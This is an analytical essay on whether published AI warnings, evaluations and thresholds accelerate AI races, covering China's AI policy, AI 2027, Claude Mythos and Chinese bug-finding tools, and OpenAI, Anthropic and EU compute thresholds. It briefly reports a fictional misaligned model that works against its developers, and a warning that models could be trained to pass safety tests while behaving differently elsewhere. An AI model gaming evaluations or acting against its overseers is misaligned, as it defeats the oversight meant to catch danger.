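### China's plan of 2017

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The goal was to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion. Some Western commentators have argued that Beijing borrowed heavily from three reports on AI that the Obama administration published in late 2016.

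Those reports warned about lost jobs, unfair algorithms and autonomous weapons, but they also recommended long-term public research, training and technical standards. The Chinese plan covers the same subjects, but this is weak evidence of copying because almost any science ministry planning for AI would have chosen research, training and standards.

The plan does not name the American reports, but it says that the major developed countries were treating AI as a major strategy and hurrying out policies for it, so its drafters had probably read some of those policies. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of AI and the Chinese military, also found that Chinese strategists followed American initiatives closely.

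AlphaGo is a strong rival explanation for the plan. In March 2016, DeepMind's program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game invented in China. In May 2017, two months before the plan came out, it beat Ke Jie, the best Chinese player. Paul Mozur of *The New York Times* reported that July that two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI saw the 2016 match as a kind of Sputnik moment for officials. Officials could see from AlphaGo's wins what AI was capable of without reading a policy report.

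Chinese industrial policy on AI is older than both. Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, proposed a state-backed "China Brain" project in March 2015, and that July the State Council listed AI as a priority in its "Internet Plus" programme. In May 2016, five months before the first Obama report, four government bodies issued a three-year plan for the AI industry, so the American reports cannot have started the policy. They may have helped officials write and argue for the larger plan, but AlphaGo probably did more to convince senior leaders that AI deserved one.

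China's public spending on AI research is easy to overstate. Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University estimated in 2019 that it was probably a few billion dollars a year, far below the figures American officials had been quoting. Local governments had announced large AI funds after 2017, including one of 100 billion yuan in Tianjin, but the estimated spending was much lower than such announcements suggested.

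The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018, cited China's ambitions when it urged the US government to raise non-defence AI research funding to $32 billion a year.

### Can talk of a race start one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, argue that describing AI as a race is risky even if no race is under way. People who think they are racing have less patience for safety work and for discussing what the technology is for, and they begin to see foreign researchers as opponents. Such talk may also persuade a rival to start racing, and the original speakers will then feel that they were right.

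A simple game shows when talk could have this effect. Two governments each choose whether to race or hold back. Let G be what a government gains by holding back rather than racing when its rival also holds back, for example by avoiding rushed and unsafe systems. Let L be what it loses by holding back when its rival races. If it thinks the rival will race with probability p, it does better to race when

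pL > (1 − p)G, or equivalently p > G/(G + L).

Suppose that, for a government, falling behind is three times as bad as mutual restraint is good. It will then race once it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that its rival will. A report that raises the government's estimate from 20% to 30% could start a race that neither side wanted.

If a government would gain by racing even against a rival that held back, G is negative, and that government will race whatever anyone writes. People who believe this about the United States and China tend to see Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice as harmless but useless, but those who think both governments would prefer restraint have much more reason to care how analysts describe the competition.

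Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest presenting AI as a shared project that could benefit everyone. They wrote mainly about politicians and generals who boast about winning, but a safety researcher who warns that China might build dangerous AI first can raise p in the same way.

### *AI 2027* and its readers

*AI 2027*, which the non-profit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed story about such a race. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own research. Chinese spies steal one of the agents, and the US government starts working more closely with the company. Staff then find signs that the newest model is working against them, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee members keep using the model because they fear China, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, they slow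 down, build a safer system and keep America's lead.

*AI 2027* says in a footnote that some people mix prediction with recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and adds, "We emphatically are not doing this".

In a blog post about the reception of its story *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project reported almost a million visitors to the website within weeks, as well as talks at Harvard and OpenAI. The group also invited people who work on AI policy to play through the scenario as a war game. Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not do the same.

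Critics took that answer as proof that the story had backfired. They argued that it spent so much time on the contest with China that a politician would remember the contest and forget the misaligned AI. One pointed out that only the American system turns out safe in the story, which makes AI safety and beating China look like the same goal. Others replied that getting a vice president to treat a pause as an open question was a remarkable result for a piece of fiction.

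Neither side can show that the scenario changed Vance's mind. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a policy of American AI dominance. In February, two months before the scenario was published, Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. His answer in May fits what he already believed, and if the scenario influenced him at all, it may have made him take a pause more seriously.

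Some readers also disputed the story's forecast that America would stay comfortably ahead. AI Futures Project replied to the writer Max Harms, who doubted that China would clearly fall behind, and to a YouTube presenter who thought the story underestimated China. The forecast matters to whether the story steers investment, because a government is more likely to enter a race it expects to win.

In July 2026 the group published an essay calling for a deal among the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Axios' *First look* reports that the plan would delay superintelligence to 2040 and have companies share everything except their model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. The essay is good evidence that the footnote was sincere, but it doesn't help show how officials read the original story.

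### The call for an AI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Commissioners could have read Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which came out in June 2024 and predicted a similar government AGI project. *AI 2027* cannot have influenced the recommendation, because it was not published until April 2025.

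The evidence linking the essay to the commission's report is their timing and their shared comparison to the Manhattan Project. The comparison is weak evidence, since people had been calling for a Manhattan Project for AI for years, and Altman used the phrase to Musk in 2015. A draft, an email or a commissioner's account that mentioned the essay would be much stronger. The journalist Garrison Lovely found little support in the commission's report for the idea that China's government was racing to build AGI. If he is right, the commission overstated the evidence for a race, but its race language came from advisers who favoured one, and safety researchers may have had nothing to do with it.

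The recommendation also led to less than its wording suggests. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, borrowing the comparison with the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific research, largely from laboratories, data and supercomputers that the department already had.

### Claude Mythos: the order of events

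Claude Mythos is a better test because a company published a specific warning on a known date, and powerful people in a rival country responded to it by name.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and could write working exploits for them. *让Agent挖漏洞* (李, 2026) describes a 244-page technical document and two of the flaws, a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave some 40 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software. It said it wanted defenders to start work "before models with similar capabilities become broadly available". It expected AI to favour defenders in the long term, but thought the period before then might be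 "tumultuous".

Two months later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare.

The intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) then warned that frontier AI could reshape hacking and defence within months. Fadilpašić (2026) covered the warning on 23 June in *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*.

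On 24 June Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, told a conference in Beijing that Mythos was a "cyber nuclear weapon". He said China needed its own version because such a weapon "cannot be held solely in the hands of others" (Shen, 2026, *Mutually assured disruption?*). He then launched a Chinese version, Tulongfeng, which he claimed could find flaws as well as Mythos.

The Chinese state was slower to comment. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that officials privately feared someone would turn the model into an offensive weapon. On 13 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in the journal of China's internet regulator that named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as cyber threats. Stan (2026) notes in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* that Chen gave no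 example of an attack using either model.

Anthropic chose its partners for Project Glasswing in April, and the American government did not restrict the models until June. Some accounts reverse this order. 李 puts the American export ban first and describes the alliance as a result of it, which makes Anthropic's choice of partners look like an order from Washington.

### What 360 was building before April

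Zhou had long wanted this technology. *Do the Chinese now have their own Claude Mythos?* quotes his 2018 remark that whoever masters automated vulnerability discovery "holds the upper hand in cyber offense and defense". The Chinese state wanted it too. Cary (2021), in *Robot Hacking Games*, describes government-backed contests in which programs compete to find, repair and exploit flaws without human help. These contests followed a similar one that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in 2016, so an American example from ten years before Mythos may well have influenced Chinese investment in this technology.

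By early 2026, 360 had a working system. According to a Bloomberg story carried by Insurance Journal (2026) on 24 April, the company's "Vulnerability Discovery Agent" had found close to 1,000 unknown flaws. The story drew on a report by Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, who had reviewed a series of the company's recent Chinese-language announcements. 360 won first place at that year's Tianfu Cup, the hacking contest that produced the 2018 iPhone exploit, and said the system had found about half of the flaws the company used there.

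The two weeks between Anthropic's announcement and Benincasa's report were too short to build and test a tool like Tulongfeng. Li says it took two years of research and development, which would put its start in about mid-2024.

The June launch also seems to have included older results. Zhou boasted that Tulongfeng had found an Office flaw that had gone unnoticed for eight years. In April the company had already credited its AI agent with finding an eight-year-old Office flaw, very probably the same one. If so, much of what Zhou presented in June as China's answer to Mythos was existing work under a new name.

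The company's claims call for some caution. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that Microsoft credits one of the Windows flaws to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. Benincasa thought the system fell short of Mythos and was closer to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up individual stages of a bug hunt but does not run the whole hunt. Even so, the Tianfu Cup result and the April report leave little doubt that 360 had a serious programme before it heard of Mythos.

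Two days after Anthropic's announcement, the Chinese technology company Tencent also published a blog post about its own automated bug finder. *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026) opens with Project Glasswing and then describes what Tencent's system had found. Tencent, too, had already done the work and used the American news to introduce it.

### Four possible causes

The warning in Anthropic's announcement may have caused the Chinese response, or the model's existence may have, or Anthropic and the US government may have provoked it by deciding who could use the model. The response may also have been under way before the announcement.

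The effect of the published warning is the hardest to isolate, because Anthropic announced the danger and the model together. Earlier warnings offer a rough comparison. Shevlane and colleagues listed cyber-offence as a dangerous capability in 2023, and many reports have since repeated this, but none seems to have led a Chinese executive to demand a national answer to a particular American product. Zhou and Chen both talked about what the models could do and did not rely on Anthropic's opinion of the danger. A warning without a model would probably have had much less effect.

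The model's existence is a more convincing cause. Engineers can dispute a forecast more easily than a real flaw that experts had missed for 27 years. Zhou emphasised speed and cost, and 王 reports in *当漏洞正被AI重新定价 360想打造中国版Mythos* that Zhou claimed AI had cut the average cost of finding a valuable flaw to less than $1,000. The news would have got out even if Anthropic had described the model in the driest terms, because software companies had to repair the flaws and would have wanted to know where so many reports were coming from.

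李 adds that Anthropic was training a model to write and check code, and the model also gained the ability to attack code, which the company had not set out to build. Chinese developers are also trying to build better coding models for commercial reasons, and they would probably develop the same ability without reading any warnings about it.

Zhou's most forceful reason was that access to Mythos was restricted. American organisations could use it to scan Chinese systems, he told the conference, "but you don't even have the qualification to catch a glimpse of Mythos". He called Project Glasswing an astute move that left China at a strategic disadvantage. According to 王, he also inferred from Washington's behaviour that the US government must have seen Mythos as a new strategic capability and not merely a large model. Ishii is said to have drawn almost the same inference from the Geneva Protocol,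 that something governments go to such trouble to restrict must be worth having.

The restriction changed less for Chinese companies than Zhou implied. Anthropic had never offered its Claude models in China, and the United States had put 360 on a trade blacklist in 2020. But before April, determined users could get round the rules. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) mentions a Chinese-speaking group, including two apparent undergraduates in Hunan, that used Claude to find several zero-day flaws in a major security product. It was much harder to get unauthorised access to a model that only a few dozen vetted organisations could use. Anthropic's caution therefore gave China both a practical reason to build its own model and a good slogan for doing so.

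Zhou's speech is weaker evidence of motive than Zawahiri's private message to Atif, because Zhou was selling a product. He most wanted to sell it to state bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. His sales pitch became stronger the more frightening Mythos sounded and the more firmly America had shut China out. His remark from 2018 suggests he would have built Tulongfeng whatever Anthropic did.

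Earlier work is easily the best explanation for the tool itself, while the timing and the name "China's Mythos" came from Anthropic. Mythos most clearly changed how 360 organised access. At the same event Zhou announced an alliance, Rock Shield, which gives Chinese makers of chips, operating systems and databases priority use of 360's tools. CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026) quotes him comparing the alliance with Glasswing. Bostrom would call this a template effect, in this case a rival copying a way of getting software repaired.

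### How much sooner?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* in June 2026. It judged that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but found the practical gain in discovering them much less clear.

This gives a rough upper limit on the steering effect. If Anthropic had never built Mythos, a model with the same skill at exploitation should have appeared in about November 2026. If rivals take equally long to react whenever such a model appears, Mythos brought their reaction forward by at most seven months. A gap between actual and counterfactual spending opened in April and would have started to close in about November.

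The true figure could well be smaller. By September, OpenAI had a model that Chen named alongside Mythos. If OpenAI would have built it anyway, Chinese officials would have had proof within five months of April that such a model was possible, even without Anthropic. OpenAI may have hurried because of Mythos, which would weaken this argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected Chinese developers to match Mythos in six to twelve months.

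The seven months also apply only to people who reacted to the model's skill. A government that reacted to being denied access might not have reacted if the first such model had been open to everyone, and the effect on that government could last much longer. Epoch AI's estimate also concerns exploitation, while 360 mostly advertises discovery, where Mythos may have had little lead over anyone.

The company claimed close to 1,000 flaws in April and 3,432 on 24 June. 徐 (2026), in *以AI技术赋能全球漏洞治理，360图龙锋入选世界互联网大会实践案例*, reports that the total had passed 15,000 by early November. By this crude measure, which relies on the company's own figures, its pace rose from roughly 39 flaws a day between the April report and the launch to 87 a day afterwards.

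More spending by the company after April and better AI models would explain the doubling of pace equally well. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"* that Zhou admitted in June that Chinese models were 20% to 30% behind, and that the company said China "cannot afford to wait". As Chinese models improved, the same agents would have found more flaws at no extra cost. The totals are also hard to interpret because regulators had confirmed only 105 of the 3,432 flaws. The company's research budget for 2025 and 2026, broken down by project, would settle the question much better than any count of flaws.

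### Counting defence as well as offence

Tools that find flaws can be used for attack or defence, so launches like Tulongfeng's are hard to classify as either. Benincasa told Bloomberg that because of China's 48-hour reporting rule, improvements in finding flaws can "translate more directly into offensive use" there than elsewhere.

Most of the responses traceable to Mythos are defensive. Mozilla used the model to find more than 270 flaws in its Firefox browser. According to 李, Project Glasswing had grown to more than 200 organisations by May and had found over 10,000 serious flaws, nearly all still unpatched. American officials briefed banks, and German authorities warned of serious disruption. In China, 360 launched an automatic defence system called Yitianzhen alongside Tulongfeng. The day after Chen's article, the country's internet regulator released a new version of its AI governance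 framework, which is not legally binding and treats loss of control over AI as a core risk.

| Response | Purpose | Under way before 7 April? | Evidence of a link to Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing repairs | Defence | No | Strong: members used the model itself |
| 360's Tulongfeng | Both | Yes | Strong for the launch and its publicity, weak for the tool |
| Rock Shield alliance | Defence | No sign of it | Strong: Zhou compared it with Glasswing |
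| Tencent's bug finder | Both | Yes | Only the way the company presented it |
| China's AI governance framework | Defence | Yes, in an earlier version | Weak: Chen's article came out a day before |
| Chinese state-linked groups' use of open models | Offence | Unclear | None so far |

*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) provides the evidence for the last row. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after handing some of the work to DeepSeek and other freely available models. These models are cheap and have weak safeguards, which is reason enough for hackers to use them. Lee also describes a scanning platform that contractors for Chinese security agencies had been running since 2018, so large-scale automated searching for targets was not new.

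Other claimed responses look like plans that predate the warnings. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) presents a new training alliance of Chinese universities and companies as part of the response to Mythos. The members signed their agreement in late June. Eight universities rarely reach an agreement within eleven weeks, and China has been short of security staff for years.

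State support for tools like 360's seems to be growing. *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (新浪网, 2026) reported that in October a government research institute published the first results of an assessment for bug-finding agents, and that 360's Tulongfeng was the first to pass. Official approval helps a company win public contracts, though the institute may have been planning the assessment before April.

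By mid-September, reports of vulnerabilities had reached record levels, but Martin found no matching rise in cyberattacks. This is encouraging for Anthropic's decision to give defenders a head start, but it is a fairly weak test, because the best state hackers try not to get caught and an agency that began a new programme in April might have had little to use by September. Public counts also tend to make the response look more defensive than it was. Anthropic announced up to $100 million in credits for Glasswing's members, but Chen's ministry does not publish what it spends on hacking, and he did not mention China's own operations in his article.

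## Evaluations, thresholds and control lists as targets

Tests, legal thresholds and control lists define what counts as having a dangerous capability, which general warnings leave to the reader. This gives engineers a specific criterion to work toward or avoid meeting. The Chinese company 360 could present its bug finder as the first to pass an official assessment only because a government institute had created one.

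A threshold set in a safety or governance document can redirect work in two ways. Teams have a new reason to pursue the flagged capability if reaching the threshold brings customers, funding or prestige, since they can now prove that they have it. In that case, company goals and advertisements should use the document's own measure. If reaching the threshold instead brings legal duties or a sales ban, teams have a reason to stop just short of it, and there should be many products slightly under the limit and very few slightly over it.

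### When a danger test becomes a benchmark

Shevlane and colleagues recommended that dangerous-capability evaluations cover a wide range of difficulty and ideally give a numerical score, so that researchers can watch a model approach a danger point. Engineers who want to improve a model look for the same features in a benchmark.

They also described how testing could spread the capabilities it measures. A published result might show that a new offensive technology is possible and encourage investment in weapons programmes, hacking or digital repression. Other developers could use the test questions as training data. The techniques testers use to draw out a hidden ability would help anyone with a similar model.

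A model that does well on tests for dangerous capabilities is usually strong in general, so they also worry that a competitor who sees the scores before launch may realise it is behind and cut safety work to catch up. As one remedy, they suggest that companies warn each other promptly about alignment problems, but report a dangerous capability only when it passes a fairly high threshold, and hold back the details until launch.

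*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) suggests that even competitors might gladly share carefully defined risk thresholds, but it is more guarded about sharing elicitation methods. The distinction is useful because a threshold shows a rival which capabilities others fear, while a good elicitation method helps the rival obtain those capabilities. The paper also calls for test materials to be kept secure so that developers cannot game the tests.

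These arguments are about what could happen, and neither group offers a case in which a published score led a rival to invest. The history of MLE-bench comes fairly close. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses severe risks, published this test of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle in October 2024. OpenAI has used the results to judge how near its models are to improving AI by themselves. The company also released the code, and outside teams began to compete on the test. In 2025 Microsoft researchers cited their R&D-Agent's MLE-bench ranking to promote it as the leading machine-learning engineering agent. Google researchers introduced an agent called MLE-STAR by reporting that it had won medals in 63% of the competitions in a shorter version of the test.

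MLE-bench clearly became a target that teams pursued for publicity. It is much less likely to have prompted their work, since Google had been selling automated machine learning since 2018 and Kaggle's rankings already offered a way to compare results. Without the test, the teams would probably have built similar agents and publicized a different score. The test may have shifted their effort toward problems with a clear score and away from parts of research that are harder to measure, such as choosing what to study.

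A test can also encourage developers to make a model look safe. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a company could train a model to pass safety evaluations without changing how it behaves elsewhere, much as Volkswagen built cars that ran cleanly only during emissions tests. They suggest that auditors keep some tests private. Private tests would also be harder to use as training targets for dangerous skills, but fewer outsiders could check the results.

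### Automated AI research as threshold and goal

AI development was one of the nine dangerous capabilities in the 2023 taxonomy. The worry is that AI that speeds up AI research could improve faster than people can test or control it. Laboratories want the same capability because research staff are scarce and expensive, and a company that automates their work could pull ahead of its rivals. In *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, Perrigo (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic warning about self-improving AI while working to build it.

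OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten its security. A model reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps that pace up for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

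OpenAI published these thresholds in April 2025, when it judged its new o3 and o4-mini models to be below High in every category. Six months later, Sam Altman announced a goal that sounded rather similar. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), he thought it plausible that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these aims the "core thrust of our research program".

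On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal. By "research intern", OpenAI means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. The milestone, a step towards a danger threshold, became product news later that month when Altman told an audience of software developers "We now have an AI research intern", which Constantin (2026) quoted in the headline of *‘We now have an AI research intern’*.

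The High threshold and the intern goal are similar but not identical. An intern ranks below a mid-career engineer, and OpenAI measured its intern by the tasks it could finish, while the High threshold is based on how much a model helps the whole research staff. The 2028 goal is harder to separate from the Critical threshold. If the automated researcher is better than human scientists, it will meet one of the two definitions of Critical, and OpenAI will have set a date for reaching a point where its own 2025 rules call for a halt.

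That outcome is hard to judge because the line is loosely defined. An online critique, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI never defines a "generational" improvement or "several months", and that no outside body evaluated its GPT-5.5 model for self-improvement. The critique proposes using an external measure instead, with a halt once models can complete tasks of a certain length half the time. A precise line would be easier to enforce, but it would also give rivals a clearer numerical target.

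### Which came first?

Putting the warnings and the goals in order helps to test for reverse causation.

| Date | Warning or threshold | Goal or product |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | The mathematician I. J. Good predicts an "intelligence explosion" once machines can design better machines | |
| 2016–2018 | | Google researchers use AI to design neural networks, and Google sells a version as AutoML |
| May 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues list AI development as a dangerous capability | |
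| July 2023 | | OpenAI sets out to build an automated alignment researcher |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework covers self-improvement | |
| August 2024 | | Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, releases The AI Scientist, which runs experiments and writes papers |
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for automated AI research | |
| April 2025 | OpenAI makes self-improvement a risk category of its own | |
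| October 2025 | | Altman announces the intern and researcher goals |

Google's researchers were automating part of their own job about seven years before the 2023 taxonomy, so the taxonomy cannot have started the field. The safety frameworks are even less likely to have started it, because the companies that wrote them were already building the technology. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can describe a plausible route to severe harm and measure progress along that route. Staff who apply those tests will naturally pick capabilities that their colleagues expect to have soon.

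Good's prediction is early enough to have influenced everyone in the table. He presented the first ultraintelligent machine as the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. That is as much a promise as a warning, and we can't tell which attracted readers. Investors like the idea. In early 2026 the start-up Ricursive Intelligence, whose name plays on recursive self-improvement, raised $300 million to have AI design the chips that run AI. Its two founders had done similar work at Google years earlier, so again the work came before the label was fashionable.

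The reasons laboratories give for their research are a better argument for a steering effect. In July 2023 OpenAI cited the danger of superintelligent AI to justify work on an automated alignment researcher, and promised the project 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In September 2026 it wrote that it was pursuing automated research partly because this could help to solve alignment and build defences. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saying that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is "the need to build defensive systems". Kahn calls the argument circular, because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Pachocki also wants companies to slow down until safety research catches up, which Kahn finds somewhat contradictory.

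On this account, warnings steered money into the capability they flagged by making it look like a remedy for the danger as well as a source of it. But both statements were public, and a company that wants to build something profitable has good reason to mention its benefits for safety. OpenAI's later conduct also suggests that safety was the lesser motive. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the alignment project never received its promised computing power, and OpenAI dissolved the team that May. The company kept the goal of an automated researcher, which became central to its research programme. The warnings probably gave some staff a reason to work on automated research with a clear conscience. They are unlikely to have made much difference to when that work began, because any laboratory selling coding agents would have tried them on its own code.

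### Anthropic reaches its own line

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is stricter in one respect, since it requires AI to double the pace of progress rather than multiply it by five. It is one of the capability thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that would call for stronger precautions. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach it. A single model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Alternatively, the company could observe or expect progress at twice the pace it would reach without much help from AI. In that case, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Doubling each researcher's output would not be enough, because computing power and other bottlenecks could hold back the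 overall pace.

Anthropic made the announcement in its prospectus for a sale of shares. When it first filed the prospectus, on 26 October 2026, it warned that it might notice a large acceleration only afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. IT之家's *Anthropic警示* (2026) translates another addition from the same day, that the company might soon reach the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is a forecast about the company's research as a whole. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July.

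A sceptic could read Anthropic's S-1 filing as an advertisement. IT之家 notes that a prospectus is both a disclosure and a sales document, and a promise of self-improving models might excite investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads "closing the loop", or having AI build its own successors, as the core of the company's business plan. In Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

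Several details count against this reading. Anthropic put the statement among its risk factors, where companies have legal reasons to disclose bad news. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and a company eager to advertise the news would probably not have left it in an amended filing. Anthropic also wrote that it does not plan to let Claude design new frontier models without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. The business plan does show that the company is aiming for the capability, but it is weaker evidence that the threshold led the company to pursue it.

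Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. The company thought full self-improvement could bring enormous benefits but also increase the risk of losing control.

Reaching a capability threshold now has milder consequences for Anthropic than it once would have. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund write that the old policy tied each capability level to required safeguards and included a commitment to pause. The current version separates the company's own plans from tougher recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Its own plans include recording all critical AI development work, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by people and models, and submitting risk reports to outside review.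 A company with Anthropic's resources would probably not slow its research to avoid these duties, real as they are.

### What a restriction does to the work it covers

OpenAI unintentionally produced useful evidence about what happens when a threshold restricts work on a model. On 7 August 2026 it found preliminary signs that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking, and it confined work on the model to more secure computers. OpenAI measured the computing power its researchers used for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. In the following week, use fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models. The increase offset about 85% of the fall.

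These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the computing power in the analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction mostly moved work to models it didn't cover. The data cover one week at one company, just after a security incident had disrupted everyone's routine, and OpenAI describes the pattern only as consistent with substitution. Researchers there also told the company that they had found other uses for the computing power. A rule that limits one type of model may still improve safety if the alternatives are less dangerous, but the drop in restricted work may overstate the drop in AI development.

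### Compute thresholds

Legislators have preferred compute thresholds, which are simpler. They can apply one before anyone tests a model, because developers have to plan and pay for the training in advance.

| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | Duties began in August 2025. The Commission's power to fine began in August 2026 |
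| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Report training plans and safety tests to the federal government | President Biden issued it in October 2023. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |

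The European threshold creates a presumption. A developer can argue that its model lacks the capabilities the law addresses, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate where it stands. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is therefore about

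C = 6 × N × D.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 times the computation set by the European threshold, but only 36% of the amount that triggers California's law. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 is similar. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. To stay under the European threshold, a developer could train on the same 15 trillion tokens but keep the model below about 111 billion parameters, or keep all 400 billion parameters but stop after about 4.2 trillion tokens. Either change would usually make the model noticeably worse.

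Some models contain many specialised parts and use only a few of them for each token, so N is the number of parameters in use. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. Yet when it came out in December 2024, it competed with models well above that threshold.

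### Do developers stop short of the line?

Economists who study taxes look for bunching, an unusual number of people who earn just less than the amount at which a higher rate begins. If compute thresholds steered developers, models should bunch just below the thresholds.

There is little sign that the EU's compute threshold has influenced how much compute developers use to train their models. The research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations by June 2025, a year and a half after European lawmakers agreed on that threshold. GPT-4, the leading model during the negotiations, had probably used about twice that amount, so the threshold was set near the existing frontier. Complying with the law also costs little compared with building such a model, and before the law applied, the largest developers had already promised to do much of what it requires.

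This evidence would miss a small amount of bunching. Leading companies no longer publish how much computing power they use, and outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so outsiders could not distinguish a model at 9 × 10²⁴ from one at 1.1 × 10²⁵. Outsiders also pay the least attention to the companies most tempted to stay just under the threshold, such as a medium-sized European developer without a large legal department. Regulators who receive notifications could check for bunching much better than outsiders can.

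Distillation and inference-time computing have made it easier to build a strong model below the compute thresholds. Distillation uses a large model's answers to train a smaller one. Inference-time computing lets a finished model work longer on each question, which moves some of the computing to after training, where the threshold doesn't count it. A critic of compute thresholds could suspect that developers adopted both to escape regulation.

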